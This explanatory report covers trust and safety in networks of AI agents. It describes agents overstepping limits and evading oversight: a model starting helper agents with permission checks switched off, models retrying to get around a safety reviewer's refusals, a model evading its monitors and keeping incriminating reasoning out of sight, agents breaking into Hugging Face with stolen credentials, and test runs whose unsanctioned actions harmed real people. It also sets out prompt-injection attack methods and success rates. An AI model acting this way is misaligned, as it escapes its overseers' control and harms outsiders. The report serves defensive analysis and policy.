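Operators can also escape a bad reputation by opening new accounts, which are easy to create. A good reputation can mislead buyers too, because an operator can replace an agent's model overnight and keep the rating that the old one earned. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that older rating systems, such as EigenTrust, assume a fairly stable participant behind each name.

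These problems are worst in markets where agents pay each other in digital currency and new accounts need no approval. According to *AgentValve* (2026), such markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. Ranking sellers by their sales doesn't help much, because a seller can buy from itself through fake customers and lose only the transaction fees.

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Circle, a digital-currency company, tested ratings that are harder to fake, using records of 66 million agent payments worth $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. They rated each seller by how well past payments connected it to businesses and customers that the buyer already had reason to trust. One method treats each past payment as a pipe and calculates how much could flow through the network from the buyer to the seller. If the buyer's trusted contacts have paid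 a fraudster's accounts only $10, no more than $10 can flow to those accounts, even if the fraudster adds a thousand more that pay each other large sums.

In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings seen by 813 buyers cost about 20% of everything those buyers had spent. This was about 23 times harder than manipulating the standard method, which recommends whatever similar buyers chose. However, an honest new seller also has no connections, so at first it looks much like a fake one.

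### What does a signature prove?

Most proposals for identifying agents rely on digital signatures. The signer creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If somebody changes a single character of the message, the check fails.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. To learn who that is, the recipient needs a reliable link between the key and a name. The signature also doesn't prove that the text is true.

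The table compares the five main proposals. A provider is a company, such as OpenAI or Meta, that runs an agent as a service for many people. The operator is the person or organisation the agent acts for. None of the proposals can show that a sender is a person, and all recognise only agents that identify themselves.

| Proposal | Same agent as before? | Who is the operator? | What has the operator allowed? |
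|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agent cards | Same publisher | Publisher only | No |
| Signed web requests | Same provider | Provider only | No |
| Payment mandates | Partly | Partly | Yes, for purchases |
| Agent identifiers | Yes | If the linked record includes it | No |
| Authenticated delegation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Signed cards and signed requests

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), the card that describes an agent can carry a signature. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the signature can show that nobody has altered the card and that it comes from a recognised signer, provided the recipient has decided which signers to accept. But signing is optional, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this assurance exists only where agents choose to sign.

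Public cards are still rare. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes a search of 36.1 million internet domains that found only 310 cards. The search would have missed agents that companies use only internally, and there seem to be no published figures for how many cards are signed. The paper also lists ten ways to manipulate a card, some of which exaggerate an agent's abilities or steer other agents into choosing it. A signature prevents outsiders from manipulating somebody else's card, but a dishonest publisher can sign a misleading card of its own.

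With Web Bot Auth, a provider signs each web request that its agent sends and publishes the public key on its own website, where the receiving site can fetch it. The main aim stated in the draft standard, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), is to let a site tell that it is dealing with the same party as before. According to the draft, a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", or about whether the agent is harmless or has permission for what it is doing.

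The signature has to cover the site's domain but not the content of the request, so someone who copied a signed request could reuse it on the same site, with a different message, until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare, the internet company that proposed the scheme in May 2025, suggests about a minute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. A forum that accepts posts from agents should probably require the signature to cover the content too.

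Several large providers now sign at least some requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed requests, while six imitated ordinary human browsing. Since then, Amazon's agent service has started signing, and Google signs some of its agent's requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that around 12 October Meta began signing a small number of requests from Muse, its personal agent, and from a search crawler.

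Websites have good reason to want these signatures. DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, reported millions of fraudulent requests in early 2026 that impersonated AI agents, especially Meta's and OpenAI's, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Traffic Surging While Most Organizations Lack Visibility*. However, a genuine signature from Muse shows only that the request came through Meta, not which Muse user was behind it.

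### Who allowed the purchase?

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol links each mandate to a digital fingerprint of the transaction. If a customer approves a pair of running shoes for $120, the agent can't use the same mandate for a $900 watch. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead lets a shop check that it is dealing with a recognised agent.

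A mandate can still fail if a shop or payment company accepts it twice, for example when two copies arrive at once. The paper cites a proposed fix that makes each mandate usable only once. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard built their schemes on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Agents have since made real card payments, but there seem to be no published figures for how many purchases use mandates.

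### Identifiers and delegation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a separate identifier for each running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session, linked to information that others can look up. A model's name is often not specific enough. Nearly all of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's server in July ran on two models, so knowing the model would not have told them apart. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier, unlike an ordinary login token, could connect an agent's actions across sites and link the agent to any helpers it creates.

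No common system for identifying an agent and whom it speaks for seems to exist yet. The closest are probably the registries in digital-currency markets, where anyone can get an identity without approval.

The most complete proposal is South, Marro and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). A delegation is a record showing that an agent acts for a named operator, for stated purposes and within stated limits. South and colleagues would build it from three tokens, which are small signed files:

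1. The first identifies the user and comes from a service where the user already has an account.
2. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and weaknesses.
3. The third, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

An airline that received all three could check that this agent may book flights for this customer, for up to $500, until Friday. The system would reuse existing website login standards. But South and colleagues warn that limits written in ordinary language, such as "don't reveal private emails", are too ambiguous to enforce on their own. They recommend precise rules about which files, accounts and tools an agent can use. An AI model could draft these rules from the user's instructions for the user to approve.

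Limits also have to hold when an agent passes part of a job to another agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that can only keep or narrow a permission at each step. An agent allowed to spend $500 could let a helper spend $400, but not $600. But it could also let a second helper spend $400, and together they might spend $800. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total, and *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money against an overall limit before each transaction.

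Delegation tokens for agents are still mostly at the design stage, though companies already widely use the login standards behind these tokens. At an Internet Engineering Task Force meeting in November 2026, three groups discussed how to identify agents or trace whom they act for.

### A verified agent can still do harm

Identifying an agent is most useful after something has gone wrong. If OpenAI had signed every request its agents made, DseWiki's moderator could have found out on the first day whose agents they were, complained to the company and blocked all of them with a single rule. The agents could not have evaded the block by changing their names, because the harness, not the model, adds the signature. They would have had to bypass the harness.

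But a signature would not have made the agents behave better. Jarvis, the agent that emailed a Social Security number to a stranger, did represent its owner. The buyer in Anthropic's market that agreed to pay $65 for a broken bike could have given the seller a valid mandate. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) compares identity to knowing who is at the door, which does not settle whether to open it.

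*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends both checking an agent's credentials and limiting what anyone can do without further confirmation. The limits help because some agents work through the customer's own browser, so a service may be unable to tell them from the customer. A spending cap, for example, works whether or not the service can tell who is buying.

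Someone who steals a key can pose as its owner and exploit the owner's reputation, as could anyone who had obtained Moltbook's leaked access tokens. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a key immediately. The provider can remove the key from its website, but other sites may accept it until they next refresh their copies, which could take a day with the setting in the draft's example.

Agents that identify themselves can also become easier targets. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) warns that a site can show different content to agents that declare themselves. An operator who opened the same page in a browser might see nothing wrong. If an identifier also reveals which model an agent runs on, an attacker can pick a message known to work on that model. These risks give honest operators a reason to stay anonymous, unless the law requires identification.

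### Could a forum admit only agents?

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, to keep bots out. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that AI agents can use their reasoning to solve them. Signatures don't expose a dishonest agent, because it can leave its requests unsigned. Most people's requests are unsigned too, so Meunier and Major warn sites not to draw any conclusion from a missing signature. Sites that want to find undeclared agents have to look for clues in how a visitor's browser behaves.

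The opposite test, which would let agents in and keep people out, may be even harder to build because people can use agents to pass it. Anyone could have pasted Moltbook's mathematical puzzle into a chatbot and then posted their own text. A time limit of a few seconds would stop people who copy by hand, but not a script that sends the puzzle to a model and posts whatever its owner has typed.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) addresses the problem of verifying agents on the web. But even a perfect test could show only that an agent sent a message, not whether the agent wrote it or its operator dictated it.

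### Can agents be accountable without exposing their users?

Flanagan's main worry is that identifying agents will make it easier to track the people who use them. An airline's website might already record that somebody looked at flights. An agent's request could reveal much more, such as the traveller's medical condition, their budget, and that they are going to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. If every site saw the same identifier, they could combine what each had learned.

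Pseudonyms are one way to distinguish between the users an agent acts for. Cloudflare now offers sites a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one user of a shared agent, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. A site can use the code to block one abusive user without knowing their name or blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Such codes protect privacy better if each user has a different one on every site, because the sites then can't easily compare records. A single code used everywhere would reveal nearly as much as a name.

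South and colleagues also suggest credentials that disclose only the necessary facts. A shop could learn that an agent is allowed to spend $120 without learning whose agent it is, though the shop might still need a delivery address.

Pseudonyms bring back the Sybil problem if one person can have as many as they like. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent this. In one version, an issuer checks once that somebody is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, and gives them a credential. The person's software then creates a different pseudonym for each site and reuses it on every visit. A forum could allow one vote per person, however many agents they run, without learning anyone's name. South and colleagues propose combining such credentials with delegation, so that a space reserved for people could also admit agents acting for verified people.

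This would make fake votes much more expensive, but not impossible. People might rent out their credentials, and at $10 each, an attacker could again outvote 1,000 participants for $10,010. The issuer would also gain a lot of power. If it required a passport or a face scan, people who had no passport or refused the scan could lose access to every site that relied on its credentials.

Web Bot Auth has already prompted a similar concern about gatekeeping. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that providers must apply to join the company's directory of recognised agents. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* complains that applicants must also meet Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes agents that stop sending traffic. Someone who runs a single OpenClaw agent at home would probably never qualify. Sites can also use identification for purposes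 unrelated to safety. For example, Cloudflare's customers can choose to block some agents only on pages that carry advertisements, presumably because agents don't look at advertisements.

The protocol itself needs no gatekeeper, because anyone with a website can publish a key and start signing, and each site can decide which keys to trust. But an attacker can also set up new websites cheaply and sign from each of them. A small forum that can't investigate every unfamiliar key will have to rely on someone else's list. Being able to choose among several lists would make it less dependent on any one company, and Cloudflare has published a common format that would allow others to run their own.

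## Which technical limits reduce the harm, and how well do they hold?

Training has made the newest models much harder to fool, but an attacker who can keep trying still often gets through. Limits hold better when ordinary software enforces them, because they work even if a message has completely misled the model. These limits also make agents less flexible, which gives operators a reason to leave them off. No single limit prevents every kind of harm, but a few modest ones together can stop a hostile message from spreading.

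### How often do current models give in?

Developers train models against prompt injection by generating attacks and rewarding the model for carrying on with its operator's task. They publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Several cards include results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which collected about 1,800 attacks from public competitions. The attacks are designed to make an agent steal data, delete files, compromise a system or make payments. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

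| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

A single prompt injection attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.1% of the time. Anthropic's models ran without their special prompt injection detectors, while OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards on, so the real gap between the two companies' models may be wider than the measured one.

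The scores also depend on which attacks the test includes. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported a score of 2.0%. By September, the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the same model scored 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun to let older models answer some requests during the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, is a harder test because it improves with practice. Its strongest version trained on 40 coding scenarios and then made 200 attempts in each of those same scenarios.

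| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, detector on | Scenarios with a success, detector on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 38 of 40 | 13% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 40 of 40 | 18% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 36 of 40 | 16% | 35 of 40 |

The detector inspects whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, before the model acts on it. It cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. It therefore helps much more against an attacker who tries once than against one who tries 200 times.

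Anthropic considers this test highly permissive towards attackers, since real attackers rarely know an agent's exact set-up and each attempt could expose them. That argument is good for a company's private coding agent but weaker for a public forum, where anyone can read the posts and instructions that the agents read.

All the successful attacks in Fable 5.1's run without the detector went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic passes requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests in this run. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against hacking therefore made these attacks more likely to succeed, although it may have left Fable 5.1 with the milder requests.

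Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than the success rate of a single attempt would lead one to expect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for very strong attacks on that earlier model: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. An agent probably resists reliably in some situations and is weak in others, so repeating an attack in the same situation helps less and less. An attacker can avoid this limit with a forum post, which can reach hundreds of agents in different situations at once.

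Resistance also varies with how the agent works. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. When it worked through a screen, as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Seven months later, in a similar test, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts.

Anthropic got its best result by combining the detector with a second program that checks the agent's actions. With both running, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. That result is still statistically compatible with a weakness in up to about 3% of similar scenarios, and the attacks had originally targeted an older model. Determined attackers have beaten many published defences, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be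 fully solved.

A model trained to distrust instructions might also ignore legitimate requests from other agents. There seem to be no published figures on how much this training harms performance in an agent network.

### Giving an agent less to lose

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Suppose an operator wants an agent to buy a second-hand bicycle for at most $150. The operator could give the agent a payment card that works once, on one marketplace, up to that amount, and no access to email. A hostile message could then cost the operator at most $150 and could not expose the inbox.

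The limit becomes inconvenient when the task changes. If the seller asks when the buyer can collect the bicycle, the agent needs the operator's calendar. The operator could let the agent see only which hours are free on Saturday, but somebody has to set that up.

Agents should not choose their own permissions. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes gave automated jobs broader access than they needed. Through monitoring, Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Together with other attempts to get around controls, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the output that Anthropic monitored. Even at that rate, a company that uses agents heavily could see many such cases.

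Nobody seems to have measured how much least privilege alone reduces the harm that agents do to each other. The operator can at least work out the maximum financial loss in advance.

### Keeping a seller's words away from the payment

A spending limit doesn't control who receives the money. In an ordinary shopping agent, the same model reads the sellers' messages and decides whom to pay. A seller could claim that the marketplace's payment system is down and tell buyers to send the money to another account.

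A safer design would divide the work:

1. A planner model reads only the operator's request. It writes a short program that searches the listings, collects each bicycle's size, price and condition, chooses the cheapest suitable one and pays for it.
2. A reader model reads the sellers' messages but has no tools. It can only fill in a form with two numbers, for size and price, and one of four words for the condition.
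3. The harness runs the program. It takes the payee from the marketplace's own record of the listing and refuses any price above $150.

The false notice may fool the reader completely, but the form has no field for a payee. The message also can't add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing the program before the reader opened the message.

The seller can still lie about the bicycle, or persuade the reader to mark a badly damaged one as "excellent". The operator would then pay a real seller up to $150 for a bad bicycle. The design also loses some good deals, because the form has no space for an offer such as a lock for another $10.

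*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, the best-known system of this type. CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. It also labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and the harness checks these labels before every action. For example, an operator could require that a payee's account number come from the marketplace's records. An account number from a seller's message would have the wrong label, so the harness would stop the payment or ask the operator.

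On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task.

Labels could also help with an agent's memory. A note based on a stranger's post could keep the stranger's label, so the harness would still treat the note as untrusted a month later.

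Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where information comes from and where it may go. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect prompt injection "deterministically", meaning the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Agents that work through a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before choosing each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had a planner write out the possible paths in advance. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected models, and a hostile page could still push an agent onto the wrong path.

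These designs work better for tasks that can be planned in advance than for conversations. A planner can write the steps for buying a bicycle before it hears from any seller, but it can't plan a forum discussion or the response to a colleague's next request that way.

### When should a person have to approve?

When the harness stops an action, it can prompt the operator for a decision. This works well for rare and costly actions. If an agent makes two large purchases a week, the operator will probably remember asking for each one and can check the payee and price in seconds. An hour's wait for an answer rarely matters.

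Human approval is harder to sustain for routine actions. An agent that opens pages, edits files and sends short replies might take 200 actions a day. At 15 seconds each, approving them would take 50 minutes. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the operator would see one about every 50 days, after approving about 10,000 harmless ones. Few people would still be reading the requests by then. Many routine actions also look harmless on their own. Forwarding an email, for example, can be helpful or very harmful, depending on what the email contains and who asked for it to be forwarded.

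OpenAI's tests fit this pattern. The company put its models in realistic workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a policy about when to ask the user first. The table shows how often two kinds of harm occurred.

| Model | Harm | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% |
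| GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Data leaks | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented four fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but little more than a third of its leaks, and it made no real difference to Astra's leaks. An agent can easily recognise a purchase as a time to ask first, but it can leak information in the middle of an ordinary message.

The harness, rather than the agent, should write the approval request and show the actual payee and amount. An agent misled by a false story about a broken payment system would probably repeat that story when asking for approval.

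Developers increasingly use a second model to check routine actions. The default mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses one to block actions that look dangerous, and OpenAI's Codex has a similar check called Auto-review. After Auto-review refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of test runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did. Using a second model avoids the problem of bored human reviewers, but a persuasive message might mislead both models.

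### What can a platform limit?

A platform can protect agents whose operators took no precautions, and posting limits are probably the easiest place to start. Moltbook's restrictions on new agents sharply reduced their activity. A limit of one post every half hour would hinder few honest agents. It would allow each account 48 posts a day, so an attacker who wants 4,800 would need 100 accounts. The limit's strength therefore depends on how well identity checks stop one person from opening that many.

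Attackers can get around duplicate detection by rewording their posts, as Zenity did on Moltbook. Comparing links would catch some messages that comparing text misses, because agents in the AgentWorm tests passed links on unchanged. A popular news story would also produce many identical links, so the platform should examine the linked page before deleting anything. It could then send agents to the copy it examined instead of the live page.

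Scanning skills creates a lot of work for reviewers. If a registry scanned 10,000 skills, 2% of them malicious, the best scanner that Yang and colleagues found in use at a registry would produce about 1,930 warnings, most of them false. At ten minutes per warning, a reviewer would need about 320 hours, or eight working weeks, to check them all. The registry could instead block every flagged skill, but it would lose more than a sixth of the harmless ones.

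Quarantine means holding something back until somebody has checked it. Suppose a forum delayed every post by an hour. A hostile message that needs a new post for each step would take at least ten hours to go through ten rounds, instead of less than two hours. A moderator who checked the forum twice a day might then catch it in time. An honest exchange of ten replies would also take ten hours, so delaying only posts with links or commands would be better.

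A platform can also quarantine any agent that has repeated a known hostile message, blocking it from posting until its operator has cleaned its files, because deleting the post would leave the message in the agent's memory.

Automatic pauses could take effect much faster than a moderator could act. The five-second trading halt in 2010 probably helped one market recover. A forum could hide a link once 20 accounts had posted it within an hour. If each copy led to two more, the total would pass 20 in the fourth round, reaching 31 copies. Without a pause, it would reach 2,047 after ten rounds.

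The rule that triggers a pause needs to be chosen carefully. On Moltbook, the token-claiming posts would have constantly set off a rule based on repeated text. An attacker could also trigger a pause on purpose to silence a forum, which would do less damage if the pause only hid one link instead of closing the whole site.

### Watching the whole group

Some problems are visible only to someone observing many agents at once, and the basic tool for finding them is a log. A harness can't determine which sentence prompted an action, but it can record every message that was in the model's context at the time.

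Suppose three agents each emailed an invoice to the same stranger, and each had read 15 of the 500 most recent posts. If they read at random, the chance that all three had seen a given harmless post would be about 1 in 37,000, so a post that appeared in all three logs would almost certainly be the cause. Real agents read many more of the same posts because they fetch the newest or most popular ones, so an investigator would need logs from more victims, preferably ones that visited the forum at different times.

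These logs would contain private messages, and each operator would have only its own logs. The SEC took three months to combine similarly scattered records after the 2010 flash crash. Tracing a message would be much quicker if platforms gave each one a permanent number and operators logged it in a common format.

Alerts are meant to catch problems as they happen. In July, OpenAI's agents used their message board for more than two days before they broke into Hugging Face. An alert that triggers when many agents suddenly start writing to the same place might have warned OpenAI in time, even if nobody had understood the messages.

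OpenAI now monitors all internal work in which Astra models use tools, and the system alerts people who can stop the work. The company has added similar monitoring for customers, which it says takes significant computing power. The monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, but Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to. Counting which agents write where doesn't depend on that reasoning. But OpenAI can count only its own agents, so a platform that hosts agents from many companies would need its own alerts.

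### Trials before release

Developers can also look for bad group behaviour in simulations before they release a model. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board, but no internet access. It had filled the board with requests to reveal private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

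This is a clear improvement, but each agent received messages that OpenAI had written beforehand, so the test can't show whether hundreds of Astra agents would persuade each other to do something they otherwise wouldn't. In internal testing, OpenAI had noticed contact between agents working for the same user in Codex, but it says its measurements leave this out. Anthropic admits that its automated audit has relatively little coverage of situations with several agents.

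Even a low rate of attempted contact matters in a large group of agents. On very hard hacking tasks, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases, and OpenAI found that Sol at least speculated about such contact in 43% of a sample of its runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. At a rate of 0.2%, about 20 of 10,000 agents would try, and it took only one agent to start the main board in July.

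Simulations should be closed, because open ones can harm people outside them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

A closed simulation is less realistic, though, and models may behave differently if they recognise a test. According to a judge model that reviewed signals from inside Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures from Anthropic and complains that the company gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If this awareness made the model more careful, the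 audit results would be too optimistic.

Developers can make a test more realistic by replaying real work. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with Sol. A forum's operators could replay saved posts to a new model, although this would not show how other agents would react to its replies.

### How partial measures add up

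A measure that only halves a problem can still be worth having. If each post has 40 readers and 5% of them obey it, each copy of a hostile message leads to two more, giving it an R of 2. Halving either the number of readers or the share that obey lowers R to 1, the threshold for sustained spread. Halving both lowers it to 0.5, and an average hostile post would then lead to only one more copy in total before the message died out.

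This won't always be enough. AgentWorm's highest estimate of R was 4.2, and a quarter of that is 1.05, still slightly above the threshold of 1, though even a weak third measure would bring it below. Halving the readers of every post would also halve the audience for honest posts, so a platform should apply such a limit to new accounts or suspicious links first.

The effects multiply in this way only if the measures work independently. A limit on readers and better training probably do, because the limit changes how many agents see a message and the training changes how they respond. Two detectors that learned from the same examples may miss the same messages, so the second could add very little. The calculation also covers only how far a message spreads, not the risk from an attacker who wants one particular operator's invoices and needs only one agent to obey.

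### What nobody has tried on a live network

Moltbook and ClawHub have used posting limits, duplicate detection and skill scanning with real agents. For several other safeguards, there seem to be no published trials on a live network where agents have different operators:

- separate planner and reader models, as in CaMeL
- quarantine for agents that have repeated a hostile message
- automatic pauses when a message starts to spread
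- logs that trace a message from one operator's agent to another's
- alerts for unusual joint behaviour

A platform could test the first of these by offering it to a randomly chosen half of its agents, posting harmless traps like Zenity's, and comparing how many agents in each half followed the link. This wouldn't work for quarantine or pauses, because stopping a message in one half would also keep it from reaching the other. To test those, researchers would need several separate forums, some with the safeguard and some without.

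## Who is answerable when agents harm each other or outsiders?

In principle, the operator is usually answerable. Existing law mostly treats an agent as something its operator uses, so an operator can rarely escape a bad deal by blaming the AI. This helps a victim who can find the operator, prove what the agents wrote to each other, and afford to make a claim. It helps much less when the operator is hidden, the loss is small, or no agent broke a rule. No binding law in force in December 2026 seems to deal specifically with interactions between different operators' agents.

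### A laptop that was not as described

Suppose a seller's agent offers a used laptop on a marketplace run by a separate company. It tells a buyer's agent that the battery is new and the screen undamaged, and the buyer's agent pays $400. The laptop arrives with a cracked screen and a failing battery, and is worth $150. The seller had told the agent only to get a good price, and neither the seller nor the buyer read the conversation. This case is realistic because agents in the simulated market BazaarBench sometimes sold goods that were missing or worse than described, despite instructions to be truthful.

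Two people can have a contract made by their AI agents even if neither person knew its terms. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows "electronic agents" to form a contract without anyone reviewing what they did. The contract binds the people who use the programs, not the programs themselves.

The seller is also bound by the description. Under US sales law, a factual description that forms part of the deal is a warranty, whether or not the seller knew it was false. The buyer can claim $250, the difference between the laptop's value as described ($400, if the price was fair) and its real value ($150). Fraud is harder to prove because it normally requires somebody who knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true, and here no person made the claim.

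If the seller is a business, consumer law adds penalties. According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, a business is responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA warns that a business could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. Private sellers mostly fall outside consumer law, so their buyers have to rely on the contract.

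Consumer law often depends on whether a claim would mislead an average consumer, a test that is hard to apply when the buyer is a program. The lie about the battery would have fooled a person too, but some tricks work only on agents, such as the invented treaty on coffee prices that helped a buyer get a GPT-5.1 seller to sell beans at a loss. There seems to be no ruling on whether a business misleads consumers by using a trick that hardly any consumer would believe.

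### What do the developers and the platform owe?

The buyer has a weaker claim against the companies that developed the agents. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, but in the US it generally covers injuries and damage to other property, not money lost on a bad deal. A new EU directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers the destruction of private data, so it could help someone whose photos an agent had deleted, but it does not cover a purely financial loss such as the $250. The buyer does have a contract with the supplier of their own agent, but such contracts usually limit what the supplier has to pay.

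Section 1714.46 of California's civil code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. For example, if the listing included a photo of the cracked screen, the seller could argue that the buyer's agent should have noticed it.

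The marketplace probably owes the buyer the least, unless it promised more. In the US, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and a court would probably treat a message from a user's agent as a user's post. EU law similarly protects hosts that don't know about illegal content. It also requires marketplaces to collect names and addresses from businesses that sell to consumers, but not from private sellers. Many marketplaces offer refunds voluntarily, and a buyer who has lost $250 benefits more from a refund than from the right to sue.

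### Where nobody clearly pays

Few people will go to court over $250. If only 5% of cheated buyers got their money back, a seller who gained $250 from each false description would still keep $237.50 on average. Cheating would become unprofitable only if the seller had to pay more than $5,000 in each successful case, or 20 times the buyer's loss.

Even a determined buyer may not be able to find the seller. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that somebody has to establish which AI caused the harm before anyone can be held responsible. Agents can copy themselves, split up and disappear, and what looks like one agent is often several copies running on different models. Kolt (2026), who applies the law of human agents and their employers to AI, doubts that usual remedies such as monitoring and penalties will be enough when agents make decisions that people can't interpret,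 at a speed and scale that people can't follow.

Some legal scholars have proposed making agents legal persons, as companies are, so that victims could sue the agents directly. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan disagrees in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Courts have accepted nonhuman legal persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but each has acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it, and legal personhood would not provide one, so Rajagopalan sees the problem as enforcement. Her argument is convincing in the laptop case, because a judgment against an agent with no money would not get the buyer a refund.

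In other cases there may be no wrongdoer. Competition law generally prohibits sellers from agreeing to fix prices, but not from independently matching each other's prices. If two pricing agents learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable, customers pay more even though there may be no agreement to punish. The moderator who spent weeks of evenings deleting agents' posts from DseWiki is in a similar position. The moderator had no contract with OpenAI, and the wiki let anyone edit, so it is far from clear that a court would treat the posts as unauthorised access.

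### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face is a better test of existing law because the agents used stolen credentials to enter somebody else's servers. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly enters a computer system without permission or causes this to happen. LASST also relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

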